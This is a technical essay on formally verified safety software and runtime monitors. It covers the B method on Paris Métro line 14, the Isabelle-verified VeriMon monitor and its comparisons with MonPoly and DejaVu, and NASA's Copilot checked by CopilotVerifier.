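Météor divides the track into blocks, each of which may hold only one train at a time. Sensors detect trains, but each sensor covers a fairly long stretch of track, which limits how closely trains can follow one another. The software therefore splits these stretches into shorter "virtual blocks". *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) explains that the software works out which virtual blocks are occupied from the sensors, optical barriers, position messages sent by the trains, and its own result from the previous cycle. A trackside computer then sends each automatic train a target, a point on the line that the train must not pass.

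The computer on the train must make sure the train can stop before its target. On level track, a train moving at speed $v$ with constant braking $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/2b$. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and a braking rate of 1 m/s², that is 200 metres. The safety software runs once every 350 milliseconds, during which the train covers another 7 metres, so in this simple model it must brake if the target is less than 207 metres away. Real train-protection software also accounts for the slope of the track (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020, *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*), and it brakes a train that exceeds the speed limit.

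Line 14 could also carry trains with drivers. These trains received their orders through signals, and a driver could override an order to stop. Schneider's assumption that the monitor can halt its target therefore did not hold for these trains.

### From abstract machine to Ada

A development in B starts from an abstract machine, which consists of data, properties of the data, and operations that change the data, all written in set theory and logic. The most important property is the invariant. Atelier B generates proof obligations, the formulas the developer has to prove. The initial values must establish the invariant, and every operation must preserve it (Atelier B, *ATB proof system*, 2018).

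The abstract machine usually leaves choices open. Lecomte and colleagues describe the specification of a typical train-protection function as a large condition that the new values must satisfy. The specification is deliberately written to look different from the algorithm, because otherwise the proof would only compare the specification with a copy of itself.

The developer then writes a refinement, together with a linking invariant that relates its data to the previous version's data. The principle is the same as in the refinement calculus, except that the developer writes each version in full and the tool generates the conditions to be proved. The last version, the implementation, may use only B0, a subset of B that resembles an ordinary programming language. A translator turns the implementation into Ada or C. Developers break a large program into parts by having an implementation call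 on other abstract machines, each with its own refinements.

Here is an illustration, far simpler than anything in Météor. The $N$ blocks ahead of a train are numbered from the nearest. The abstract machine stores the set $\mathit{occ}$ of blocks known to be occupied and the number $t$ of the last block that the train may enter, with 0 meaning none. Its invariant is

$$t \in 0..N \;\wedge\; \forall x \in \mathit{occ}:\; x > t .$$

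The set is empty at the start of each cycle. When a sensor reports that block $b$ is occupied, an operation adds $b$ to $\mathit{occ}$ and picks any $t$ that satisfies the invariant. If the developer forgot to change $t$, the proof would fail, since $b$ might be a block that the train already has permission to enter.

The refinement replaces the set with a single number $f$, the nearest occupied block, or $N+1$ if there is none. The linking invariant is

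$$f = \min(\mathit{occ} \cup \{N+1\}) \;\wedge\; t = f - 1 ,$$

and the operation becomes "if $b < f$ then $f := b$". This creates the proof obligation

$$f = \min(\mathit{occ} \cup \{N+1\}) \;\Rightarrow\; \min(f, b) = \min(\mathit{occ} \cup \{b, N+1\}) .$$

It holds because adding an element to a set can change the minimum only if the new element is smaller. The developer must also show that the abstract operation allows $t = f - 1$, which it does because no occupied block has a number below $f$.

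Suppose someone later adds an operation for a block that becomes free in mid-cycle. If $f$ is 3, the occupied blocks might be just block 3, or blocks 3 and 7. When block 3 becomes free, $f$ should become $N+1$ in the first case and 7 in the second, but the program can't tell the two cases apart because it stores only $f$. The proof cannot succeed, so the developer has to store more than one number.

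The abstract machine would also allow a refinement that always sets $t$ to 0, which would mean no train ever moved. RATP's validation team therefore had good reason to check on the real software both that forbidden situations, such as one train's target overtaking another train, never arose and that the system did what it was supposed to do.

These proofs do not cover timing either. Early in a cycle, $f$ may still be $N+1$ even though a sensor is about to report block 3. If an interrupt sent out the target at that moment, the train could receive permission to enter an occupied block. B covers only sequential code without interruptions, so Météor's safety software runs each cycle as a single uninterruptible task.

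### What the proofs cost and what the tests found

*Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) presents the project as a successful large-scale application of B. Abrial's *Formal Methods* cites this account and compares the project with a later one by the same manufacturer, the driverless shuttle at Roissy airport.

| | Line 14 | Roissy shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 |
| Lines of Ada generated from B | 86,000 | 158,000 |
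| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Proved automatically | 91.9% | 96.7% |
| Estimated effort on the other proofs | 7.1 person-months | 4.6 person-months |

For line 14, the tool could not complete about 2,250 proofs without a person's help. The figure of 7.1 months is an estimate that assumes one person completes 15 such proofs a day, and it excludes the work of writing 115,000 lines of B. Pelhate, who ran the safety software workshop at RATP, said the total cost of software developed in B was about the same as that of conventional development and validation. The shuttle took less proof effort for almost twice as much code because the developers had a tool that produced many of the refinements semi-automatically.

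Part of the saving came from doing less testing. Abrial reports that neither project ran unit tests, which check each small piece of a program separately. Tests of whole functions remained.

Accounts of what those tests found are hard to reconcile. Lecomte and colleagues, whose company ClearSy makes Atelier B, write that nobody detected a bug in validation, on the track or in service after the proofs were complete. RATP ran its own validation in parallel with the manufacturer's, with more than 5,000 simulator tests. But Boulanger and Gallardo report that this work produced 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and revealed 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, across three versions of three applications. The developers corrected all the safety-critical anomalies before the final release.

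Both accounts could be true. RATP may have found some of the anomalies before the proofs were finished, and others may have come from requirements that the code implemented faithfully. Boulanger and Gallardo do not break down the 110, so we cannot tell how many were in proved code. Either way, "no bugs after proof" does not mean that independent testing found nothing.

The software's service record is less disputed. Bonvoisin wrote in 2016 that it had never needed a modification since 1998, although the line had been extended in 2003, 2007 and 2010, according to Siemens Mobility's *Renewal and extension of line 14 in Paris*. This was probably possible because Météor keeps the description of the track in separate data, so an extension need not change the code. The record does not necessarily extend to the present. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) claims that the software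 first developed with B "continues to guarantee" the line's safety, but Siemens Mobility says a new automation system first entered passenger service in February 2024.

### Outside the proofs

One group of people wrote the requirements in ordinary language, and another re-expressed them in B. RATP's 400 criticisms show how much could go wrong before any proof began. Reusing requirements from another project can also cause problems. The Roissy team adapted a document written for the airport shuttle in Chicago, and Abrial reports that the resulting problems emerged only during modelling.

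The track data also needed separate checks, because the proofs assumed that it had certain properties. A tool generated the data from a description of the line. RATP reconstructed the description from the generated data, compared it with the original, and found a great many errors.

Atelier B was also part of the trusted base because its makers had not developed it formally. When its prover cannot complete a proof, users can add mathematical rules, and a false rule could make a false obligation provable. In one train-protection project that Lecomte and colleagues describe, users added 3,000 rules. A second prover confirmed 85% of them, and people wrote proofs of the remaining 450 or so for a third party to check.

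Météor used a coded processor to detect hardware faults by attaching a check code to every value. *RATP safety approach for railway signalling systems* (Chartier, 2007) explains that this code includes a remainder, a signature and a date. The remainder exposes faulty arithmetic. For example, 17 and 25 leave remainders of 3 and 4 when divided by 7, so their sum must leave 0. If a flipped bit turns 42 into 43, the remainder is 1 and the check fails. The signature shows whether the processor used the wrong variable or operation, and the date shows whether it read an outdated value. If a check fails, the hardware puts the system into a safe state. Chartier gives a theoretical failure rate of $10^{-12}$ per hour for the coded processor alone, and $10^{-9}$ per hour when transmission between train and track is included.

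The same checks catch compiler errors, because a separate tool works out in advance which signatures the program should produce, and the hardware compares them with those the running program produces. *Vital Software* (Dollé, 2006) presents this as the complement to B, with proofs covering the program and coding covering its execution. Neither covers the translator from B to Ada. If it produced the wrong Ada, the coded processor would execute that code without detecting the error.

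ClearSy later dealt with this gap by using two translators. On its platform for small safety-critical systems, one route translates B to C and uses an ordinary compiler, while the other goes through assembly language with a purpose-built compiler. Two microcontrollers each run both versions, and if any of the four results differs, the faulty microcontroller restarts. This comparison is differential testing that continues in service. It catches a mistake in either translator unless both make the same one, but it can't catch an error in the B model, which affects all four copies equally.

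One safety property that Chartier lists is that the trains' computed positions must agree with their actual positions. This depends on equipment on the track, and no software proof could establish that the sensors were right.

### Why it worked here, and what came later

Many circumstances favoured Météor. Trains move along a fixed track, so a few rules about blocks, speeds and targets cover most of what matters for safety. A stopped train is generally safe, so the monitor can stop the train whenever it cannot confirm that moving is safe. The safety software was only about a third of the program, and the team had a requirements document written specially for the project. Above all, the customer insisted on the method, paid for its tools, and had a supplier willing to become expert in it.

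Lecomte and colleagues say this combination is rare. In their experience, companies adopt formal methods when a standard or a customer requires them, or when they make some task about ten times faster. They say B has stayed within a narrow range of railway software, partly because it changes the whole development process and requires engineers who are good at abstraction.

B has been widely used within that range. According to CLEARSY, Siemens used it to develop the train control for the automation of Paris line 1. Alstom used it for Urbalis 400, a control system that has about a quarter of its market, according to Lecomte and colleagues. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) reports that one signalling system developed with B operates on more than 100 metro lines. It also cites a European study that projected the benefits of formal methods in railways at five times their cost.

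RATP could not keep requiring B, because only two suppliers used it in the early 2000s and European procurement rules required fair competition. Tenders had to accept any method of equivalent proving power, so RATP verified software after suppliers had written it. Its method, PERF, translates the supplier's code into a formal model, and a proof engine then either proves the safety requirements or produces a counterexample. Bonvoisin reports that every use of PERF revealed unsafe bugs that the supplier's validation had missed, and that replacing validation tests with proofs cut the total validation work by roughly a quarter. For an operator that buys from several suppliers, checking finished code was more practical than requiring derivation from a specification, and it still found errors before the trains ran.

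Other projects worked on the parts that Météor's proofs left out. Engineers now write the rules for track data in B's mathematical language and use a tool to check the data against them. This has cut about six months of manual checking to minutes, not counting the time to write the rules. For requirements, they use Event-B, a version of B for whole systems, including equipment and operating procedures as well as software. In 2012 ClearSy used it on line 7 of the New York subway to prove that the argument for the system's safety was sound. It wrote separate models, each a page or two long, because a single model of the whole signalling system would have been too large to read and still not detailed enough to show whether the system was safe. By 2020 Paris was using the same approach for all its new automatic lines.

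## VeriMon: a monitor generated from a machine-checked proof

Météor's proofs cover one fixed set of rules, so a monitor for other rules would have to be developed and proved correct separately. VeriMon takes its rule as an input, along with the events, and a single proof covers every rule it accepts. Its developers at ETH Zürich wrote it as functions in the proof assistant Isabelle, proved them correct, and had Isabelle generate an OCaml program from them. The algorithm is a simplified version of the one in MonPoly, an unverified monitor written directly in OCaml. People have since also run MonPoly on traces of language-model agents.

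Schneider, Basin and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, presented the first version in 2019. (This is Joshua Schneider, not the Schneider who devised security automata.)

### A rule about data and time

Suppose a company publishes a report only if a manager has approved it within the past seven days. The events now carry data: $\mathit{approve}(m,r)$ records that person $m$ approved report $r$, and nobody can list all the people and reports in advance. VeriMon's rules are formulas of metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL). "First-order" means that a formula can contain variables for data, together with "for every" and "there exists". "Temporal" means that it can refer to earlier and later events, and "metric" that it can limit the time between them. The company's rule becomes

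$$\mathit{publish}(r) \rightarrow \blacklozenge_{[0,7]}\, \exists m.\; \mathit{approve}(m,r) \wedge \big(\neg \mathit{demote}(m)\; \mathsf{S}\; \mathit{promote}(m)\big).$$

The diamond means "at some point between 0 and 7 days ago". The formula $\alpha\,\mathsf{S}\,\beta$, read "$\alpha$ since $\beta$", is true if $\beta$ was true at some point up to now and $\alpha$ has been true at every point after that. Here it defines a manager as someone who was promoted and has not been demoted since.

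The English rule leaves unclear whether $m$ must be a manager on the day of the approval or on the day of publication. In the formula, the condition on $m$ is inside the diamond, so $m$ must have been a manager on the day of the approval, and a later demotion makes no difference. If the company wants the approver still to be a manager on the day of publication, the condition has to move outside the diamond.

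### Tables of satisfying values

To find violations, the user gives VeriMon the negation of the rule, which is true of a report $r$ if someone publishes it without a recent approval by a manager. At each point in the trace, VeriMon computes a table for every part of the formula, listing the values that make that part true. Here is a short run:

| Day | Events | Managers | Approved today by a manager | Approved within 7 days | Violations |
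|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | promote(Ana) | Ana | | | |
| 2 | approve(Ana, r1) | Ana | r1 | r1 | |
| 5 | approve(Ben, r2) | Ana | | r1 | |
| 8 | publish(r1), publish(r2) | Ana | | r1 | r2 |
| 10 | publish(r1) | Ana | | | r1 |

On day 8, VeriMon takes the published reports and removes those with a valid approval. This leaves r2, because Ben is not a manager. By day 10, Ana's approval is eight days old, so publishing r1 again breaks the rule.

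For the column "Approved within 7 days", the 2019 version keeps a dated list of the tables in the column before it. At each new point, it deletes the tables more than seven days old and takes the union of the rest.

Rules about future events delay VeriMon's verdict. Suppose a company must archive each report one or two days after publishing it. The company publishes r3 and r4 on day 1 and archives r3 on day 2, and the next event is the archiving of r4 on day 5. The violation for r4 is certain once day 3 has passed, but VeriMon reports it only on day 5 because it tracks time through events. If no events occur for weeks, the verdict could be weeks late unless the system sends the monitor an empty entry each day. Even with daily entries, a verdict issued after the deadline comes too late to prevent the violation.

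VeriMon also restricts the formulas it accepts, because every table must be finite. The formula $\neg\mathit{approve}(m,r)$ is true of infinitely many pairs, so a negation with variables must be combined with a condition that supplies values for them, as $\mathit{publish}(r)$ does in the negated rule. The two sides of an "or" must have the same variables, and the left side of "since" can use only variables that occur on the right. "Until", the future counterpart of "since", must have a time limit, which excludes rules such as "nobody should wait forever for a printer".

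Users can sometimes rewrite a formula to fit these conditions, and *Relaxing safety for metric first-order temporal logic via dynamic free variables* (2022) develops a looser test. DejaVu, another unverified monitor, handles only rules about the past, but it avoids the problem by storing sets of values as binary decision diagrams, compact graphs that can also represent infinite sets. *First-order temporal logic monitoring with BDDs* (2020) reports that this representation made monitoring substantially faster than in related work.

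### What the theorem guarantees

The specification of VeriMon is the meaning of the logic. We write $\sigma, v, i \models \varphi$ if the formula $\varphi$ is true at position $i$ of the infinite trace $\sigma$ when its variables have the values $v$. Isabelle's definition has one clause for each operator. With $\tau_i$ for the time at position $i$, the clause for "since" with a time interval $I$ is

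$$\sigma,v,i \models \alpha\,\mathsf{S}_I\,\beta \;\iff\; \exists j \le i:\; \tau_i-\tau_j \in I \,\wedge\, \sigma,v,j \models \beta \,\wedge\, \forall k:\, j<k\le i \Rightarrow \sigma,v,k \models \alpha .$$

This definition is not executable, because traces are infinite and "there exists" ranges over infinitely many values. Hayes and Jones defended specifications of this kind, and the proof connects this one to an executable algorithm.

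Let $\pi$ be the finite part of the trace that the monitor has received, with its time-stamps in order. For every formula $\varphi$ that meets the restrictions, Schneider and colleagues proved that

$$\mathit{monitor}(\varphi,\pi) = \{(i,v) \mid \text{for every } \sigma \text{ that extends } \pi:\; i < \mathit{prog}(\sigma,\varphi,|\pi|) \,\wedge\, \sigma,v,i \models \varphi\}.$$

The function $\mathit{prog}$ gives the number of positions the monitor can settle from the events so far. For the archiving rule, this number is zero until day 5.

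The proof guarantees that if VeriMon reports the values $v$ at position $i$, the formula $\varphi$ is true there for those values. It also guarantees that if the events so far make $\varphi$ true at $i$ however the trace continues, VeriMon will report it after finitely many more events. When $\varphi$ is a negated rule, VeriMon therefore raises no false alarms and eventually reports every violation. The second guarantee relies on the assumption that time-stamps never decrease and that they grow without limit.

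Like the Hoare-logic proof for the spending limit, this proof centers on an invariant, in this case that the stored tables contain exactly the values the definition requires. *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Schneider and Traytel, 2026) contains all the definitions and proofs, which take about 3,000 lines of Isabelle.

### From Isabelle to a running program

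VeriMon's developers, like CompCert's, wrote functions rather than extracting a program from an existence proof. Isabelle's code generator translates the equations that define a function into OCaml, Haskell or Scala.

A developer can also give the generator a different equation after proving that it describes the same function. For example, VeriMon defines a join, which combines matching rows from two tables, by first forming every possible pair of rows. The developers proved a second equation that checks the pairs without storing them all, and generated the code from it.

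The generator produced about 2,800 lines of OCaml in 2019. Another 130 lines, written by hand, connect this code to MonPoly's parsers, which read the formula and the event log. The trusted base therefore includes:

- Isabelle's kernel, the small part of the system that checks every proof step
- the code generator and the OCaml compiler, neither of which the proof covers
- the parsers and the handwritten connecting code
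- the event log, which must contain every relevant event with the right data and time

The theorem also applies to the running program only if the program doesn't run out of memory. In tests a year later, the 2019 program crashed with a stack overflow on some formulas when each time-stamp had 500 events.

### Making a verified monitor faster

On a formula with past and future operators, the 2019 version processed about 4,000 events per second and MonPoly about 23,000. In 2020, Basin, Dardinier and colleagues closed much of this gap with two optimizations, described in *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*.

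One optimization replaces joins of two tables at a time with a method from database research that joins several at once. Suppose the value 7 appears in 1,000 rows of one table and 1,000 rows of another, but nowhere in a third. Joining the first two tables creates a million rows for 7, and joining the third then discards them all. The new method first looks for values that all three tables share, so it creates no rows for 7. A better order of joins would also help here, but for some tables every order of two-table joins creates a very large intermediate result.

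The other optimization avoids recomputing the union of all recent tables at every event. For the publication rule, VeriMon now also stores the latest valid approval date for each report. On day 8 it has the entry "r1, day 2", and on day 10 it deletes that entry because it is too old. The developers justified the change with an invariant that relates the new state to the old one. In B's terms, this is a linking invariant, and the 2019 monitor is the abstract machine.

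The 2020 version also accepts more rules. It can add up amounts, so it can express a spending limit:

$$t \leftarrow \mathsf{Sum}\; a;\; n,a.\;\; \blacklozenge\, \mathit{pay}(n,a)$$

Here $t$ is the total of the amounts $a$ over all payments so far, and $n$ is the payment number. A table never contains the same row twice, so without $n$, two payments of 2,000 on different days would produce one row and a total of 2,000.

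VeriMon also adds regular expressions to MFOTL to describe patterns in a sequence of events. For example, a regular expression can find users who log in after three wrong passwords within ten minutes, with no successful login in between. Plain MFOTL would need a separate case for each of the 180,901 ways to divide 600 seconds among the three steps.

Basin and colleagues measured both versions and MonPoly on random traces, with a limit of 60 seconds:

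| Task | Events per time-stamp | MonPoly | VeriMon 2019 | VeriMon 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join three kinds of event, 10-unit window | 200 | 0.5 s | 6.2 s | 0.3 s |
| The same | 1,000 | 38.0 s | stack overflow | 2.5 s |
| Find the most frequent value | 100 | 0.3 s | not supported | 29.9 s |
| The same | 200 | 0.9 s | not supported | over 60 s |

The join task was made hard for two-table joins by having a few values occur very often in its data. VeriMon's advantage on this task shows that a verified monitor can outperform an unverified one, but not that it usually will. On a regular expression with 1,000 events per time-stamp, VeriMon took 34.1 seconds, while Hydra, a specialized monitor for rules without data, took 0.3 seconds.

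### Faults in MonPoly and DejaVu

VeriMon was useful as a reference even while it was slow. Schneider and colleagues ran randomly generated formulas and traces through VeriMon and another monitor and looked for differences in the output. For each combination of formula size and number of variables, they tested 1,000 formulas on four traces each. Amazon later made this method, called differential testing, part of its development process for an authorization engine.

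They found two errors in MonPoly. After the end of a trace, it reported a violation at a nonexistent position. It also gave wrong answers for some formulas of the form $\alpha \wedge \neg(\beta\,\mathsf{S}\,\alpha)$ in which the two copies of $\alpha$ listed their variables in different orders. These formulas triggered a heavily optimized part of the program.

The three discrepancies in DejaVu were less serious, and all involved equations or other arithmetic relations. DejaVu could not parse formulas made up only of such relations. In some formulas, "there exists $x$" covered only values that had already appeared in the trace, so DejaVu could miss that $x = 24$ has a solution. Its developers had documented this behaviour, so it is a difference in definition rather than a programming error. The third discrepancy arose because the values covered also left out constants that appeared in the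 formula.

The 2020 tests found five more classes of problem in MonPoly:

- It gave some verdicts one position later than necessary.
- It held back other verdicts until a large enough gap appeared between time-stamps.
- Its sums and medians differed from VeriMon's in special cases, and the median of an even number of strings crashed the program.
- It miscalculated some minimums and maximums when old values left the time window.
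- Its parser accepted empty time intervals, for which the algorithm then gave wrong answers.

Hydra, too, gave some verdicts later than it could have. Most of the differences in sums and medians came from slightly different definitions, so not all seven classes of problem in MonPoly were serious bugs. MonPoly's developers adopted fixes for the five classes from 2020.

The empty intervals also raise a concern about VeriMon, because it uses the same parser. Isabelle's interval type contains only non-empty intervals, so the theorem does not apply to a formula with an empty one. The shared parser also limits the tests, because if it misread a formula in the same way for both monitors, they could agree on a wrong answer.

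Proof added a lot of work to optimizing VeriMon. The two optimizations took about 6,300 of the 15,000 lines of Isabelle in the 2020 version, twice as many as the entire 2019 monitor, although line counts do not show how many months the work took. The evidence that proof made optimization safer is stronger than the evidence that it made it slower. Two of MonPoly's errors were in special code written for speed, and VeriMon's developers had to prove that this kind of code did not change the answers. The proofs do not show that an optimization makes the program faster, so that still had to be measured.

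### Recursive rules

Some rules involve chains of unknown length. For example, a computer process may send data only to its ancestors: the process that started it, the process that started that one, and so on. Zingg, Krstić and colleagues, in *Verified First-Order Monitoring with Recursive Rules*, added definitions that refer to themselves in 2022. With $\bullet$ for "at the previous position", they can define ancestors by

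$$\mathit{anc}(u,v) := \mathit{spawn}(u,v) \,\vee\, \bullet\,\mathit{anc}(u,v) \,\vee\, \exists t.\; \big(\bullet\,\mathit{anc}(u,t)\big) \wedge \mathit{spawn}(t,v).$$

Process $u$ is an ancestor of $v$ if $u$ has just started $v$, if $u$ was already an ancestor of $v$, or if a descendant of $u$ has just started $v$.

A definition may refer to itself only at earlier positions. This rules out "$p$ is true now if $p$ is false now", which has no consistent meaning, but allows "$p$ is true now if $p$ was false at the previous position", which makes $p$ alternate between true and false. The restriction also lets VeriMon compute the result at each position from earlier results, without searching for a solution. The developers had to change the existing algorithm for "since" so that a recursive rule never waits for its own output, and they extended the correctness proof to the new version. After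 these changes, Isabelle generated about 10,000 lines of OCaml.

Whether VeriMon or DejaVu was faster depended on the rule. For a simple rule about whether an event had ever occurred, VeriMon processed a trace of length 4,000 in 0.2 seconds and DejaVu took 41.3 seconds. For the ancestor rule, VeriMon processed a trace of length 800 in 64.8 seconds and DejaVu took 8.2 seconds. VeriMon slows down on this rule because the table of ancestors keeps growing, and each new event requires work on the whole table.

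DejaVu initially crashed on two of the recursive formulas. Zingg and colleagues traced the crashes to variables whose names differed between a rule's definition and its use, and renaming them solved the problem.

### Certificates for individual verdicts

A later line of work leaves the monitor unverified and checks its verdicts instead. *WHYMON* (Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel) describes a monitor that explains each verdict with a proof tree, which breaks the verdict down into simpler claims until it reaches events in the trace. For the second publication of r1 in the example above, the tree would show that someone published r1 on day 10 and that no manager approved it between days 3 and 10. A checker, proved correct in Isabelle, can check every step of the tree.

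An explanation has to cover infinitely many possible values, most of which never occur in the trace. *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* divides these values into finitely many groups and gives one explanation for each. Earlier work from 2023 covered only events without data. According to the release history of *A Verified Proof Checker for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, the checker has handled regular expressions since February 2025.

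This makes optimization easier, because a programmer can rewrite WhyMon without changing a proof, and the checker will reject an invalid explanation. WhyMon also gives the user a reason for each alarm, which VeriMon does not. However, VeriMon's theorem guarantees that a verdict will eventually arrive, while a checker cannot help if the monitor crashes or stops producing output. The checker must also receive the right formula and trace, so the parser and the event log remain in the trusted base.

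## Copilot: generated flight monitors checked one at a time

WhyMon's checker examines every verdict while the monitor is running. When a tool generates the monitor, it may be enough to check the generated program once, before it goes into service. NASA's Copilot (unrelated to the AI assistants of the same name) takes this approach. An engineer writes a short specification, Copilot translates it into a monitor in C, and a companion tool, CopilotVerifier, tries to prove that this particular C program does what the specification requires. The check matters because a monitor that fails or runs late can disrupt other systems and threaten a whole mission (Perez 2023).

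Copilot began in 2008 as a research project of NASA, Galois and the National Institute of Aerospace. Goodloe, Scott and Perez recall in *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification* that interns wrote much of the early code. The monitors flew on test aircraft, but the team never presented them to flight safety staff as protection against a known hazard. Flight engineers found the tool clumsy, partly because it could not read the C structures and arrays that hold most of the data on board. The team eventually rewrote most of the tool. NASA engineers were also asking whether Copilot could protect drones from unsafe actions, such as flying too close to other aircraft. This use would make the monitors critical flight software, which NASA's safety officials have to approve.

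### A thermostat written as streams

A Copilot specification is a set of equations over streams, which are infinite sequences with one value per time step. Some streams, such as sensor readings, come from outside the monitor, and the equations define the rest. A trigger pairs a true-or-false stream with a function that the monitor calls whenever the stream is true.

Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, use a thermostat as their example. Its sensor gives a reading $x$ from 0 to 255, which stands for a temperature from −50 to 100 °C. To smooth out noise, the thermostat averages five temperatures, beginning with five preset values of 19.5. At time step $n$, the equations are

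$$s(0) = \dots = s(4) = 19.5, \qquad s(n+5) = \tfrac{150}{255}\,x(n) - 50, \qquad \mathit{avg}(n) = \tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{i=0}^{4} s(n+i).$$

One trigger turns the heating on when the average is below 18, and another turns it off when the average is above 21. The specification is executable, and engineers can run it in Copilot's interpreter before generating any C code.

Copilot rejects specifications that depend on future values or need an unlimited history, so it can calculate in advance how much memory a monitor needs. It would accept the spending limit, because each total depends only on the previous total and the new amount. It would reject VeriMon's rule about the ancestors of a process, because the table of ancestors has no maximum size.

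For the thermostat, Copilot generates an array of five numbers that serves as a ring buffer, in which each new temperature overwrites the oldest. The surrounding system stores the latest reading in a variable and calls the function `step` once per time step. In simplified form, the function is:

```c
void step(void) {
    float avg = average();
    if (avg < 18.0f) heat_on(avg);
    if (avg > 21.0f) heat_off(avg);
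    buf[idx] = reading * 0.5882353f - 50.0f;
    idx = (idx + 1) % 5;
}
```

With readings of 150, 95 and 120, the first three calls do the following:

| Call | Buffer before the call | Average | Trigger | New temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5 | 19.5 | none | 38.2, in slot 0 |
| 2 | 38.2, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5 | 23.2 | heating off | 5.9, in slot 1 |
| 3 | 38.2, 5.9, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5 | 20.5 | none | 20.6, in slot 2 |

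Each reading affects the average only from the next call onwards. This delay is in the equations too, so a C program that responded immediately would violate the specification. Deciding whether a thermostat should have the delay is part of validation.

### Checking each program instead of the compiler

A proof that Copilot's compiler is correct would have covered every monitor at once. CompCert has a correctness proof, as does Vélus, a compiler for Lustre, one of the stream languages that inspired Copilot. But projects such as CompCert and the verified CakeML compiler took several people several years, and Scott and colleagues had a limited budget. NASA was also already using the existing compiler. They judged that Vélus would be hard to adapt because it handles Lustre features that Copilot doesn't have.

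Copilot uses translation validation instead of a verified code generator. This means proving that each C program the generator produces behaves as its source does. Developers can then change the generator without redoing a proof, which suits Copilot because it has a new release every two months. However, each monitor needs its own proof, and the proof attempt may fail even if the C program is correct.

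Earlier versions of Copilot used a weaker check, which generated C code in two different ways and compared the two programs with a verification tool. Like ClearSy's comparison of two translators, this check could miss an error common to both programs.

### The proof for a single step

CopilotVerifier aims to show that, for all inputs, the specification and the C program call the same trigger functions with the same arguments at every time step, and that one crashes only if the other does. It uses a bisimulation, a relation between the states of two systems. Whenever two states are related and one system takes a step, the other must be able to take a step with the same visible effects, and the resulting states must also be related.

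The relation for the thermostat links the stream $s$ at time $n$ to the C program's buffer and index:

$$0 \le \mathit{idx} < 5 \;\wedge\; s(n+i) = \mathit{buf}[(\mathit{idx}+i) \bmod 5] \quad \text{for } i = 0,\dots,4 .$$

At the start, CopilotVerifier only has to check that the buffer contains the first five values of the stream, which are all 19.5, and that the index is 0.

The main part of the proof covers one call of `step` from any state that satisfies the relation. Galois' *copilot-verifier* (2025) describes how the tool fills the buffer with symbols instead of numbers and lets the index be any value within its range. Suppose the five current stream values are $v_0$ to $v_4$ and the index is 2. The relation requires the buffer to contain $v_3, v_4, v_0, v_1, v_2$. The call replaces $v_0$ with the new temperature $v_5$ and moves the index to 3. Reading from slot 3 and wrapping round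 at the end gives $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5$, which are the stream's values at the next time step. If the generated code left out `% 5`, the index would eventually go from 4 to 5, and the proof would fail.

CopilotVerifier uses an SMT solver instead of listing the five possible positions by hand. Clang, a widely used C compiler, first translates the C program into LLVM bitcode, a lower-level language. Galois's library Crucible then runs the bitcode on the symbols and produces formulas for the result, and the solver checks that they agree with the equations. If they do, the relation holds at every step by induction, like the invariant of the spending limit. The tool's design relies on this induction, but the solver does not carry it out because induction lies outside the logic it handles.

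The functions that switch the heating on and off belong to the surrounding system, so CopilotVerifier replaces them with stubs that record their arguments and the condition under which the program calls them. The solver compares these records with the triggers in the specification. The proof assumes that the real functions do not crash or overwrite the monitor's memory.

The thermostat's step produces 44 goals for the solver, and the initial state produces five more. Ten of the 44 compare values in the buffer with values in the stream, and four concern the triggers. The remaining 30 check that the program never reads or writes outside the array, so most of the goals are about memory safety rather than the thermostat's rule.

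Arithmetic can also cause crashes or undefined behaviour in C. By default, the proof fails if any input could cause a division by zero or a signed overflow. For example, a specification that adds 1 to a 32-bit reading fails because the reading might already be the largest 32-bit integer. An engineer who knows that the sensor never gives this value can add this as an assumption. CopilotVerifier also has a mode that accepts an undefined operation in the C program if the specification performs the corresponding operation on the same inputs. A proof in this mode shows that the translation introduced no new crashes, but the monitor may still crash.

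Starting from arbitrary values can make the proof fail for a correct program. Scott and colleagues give the example of a stream that alternates between 1 and 0 and selects an element from an array of length two. The index is always within bounds, but CopilotVerifier replaces the stored values with symbols that don't record the alternation, so the proof must also cover an index of 7. The engineer has to state that the index is always below 2, and the tool assumes this without proving it.

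### Faults found in a year's work

The team finished CopilotVerifier in just under a year, writing 1,854 lines of Haskell for it and adding 871 lines to an existing Copilot library. These figures do not include Crucible, which Galois had already used to verify cryptographic software, or the library that connects Crucible to SMT solvers. A team that had to build those first would need much longer.

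Running the verifier on examples from Copilot's own test suite exposed eight faults in Copilot, listed in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Experience Report)* (Scott, Dodds and colleagues, 2023). Two made the generated program use memory unsafely, four produced incorrect C code, and two were operations that meant different things in Copilot and in C. One of these operations, which returns the sign of a number, gave 1 for zero in C instead of 0. A monitor that used it to detect a stopped vehicle would have treated the vehicle as moving forward. Copilot's developers have fixed all eight faults.

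Copilot also has tests that generate random specifications and check the resulting C code. Scott and colleagues think such tests could have found some of the faults but would probably have missed some of the memory errors. This is their judgment, not an experimental result, but it is plausible because a program that reads just past the end of an array often still produces the right output.

### What the proof leaves to trust

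CopilotVerifier relies on Clang to translate the C program correctly, on Crucible to model the meaning of the result, and on the SMT solver to be right when it reports that a goal holds. Crucible has been tested extensively on problems from a software verification competition. The model of Copilot's own language has been tested less, and Scott and colleagues say they have no robust way to test it beyond careful engineering and comparing it by hand with Copilot's interpreter.

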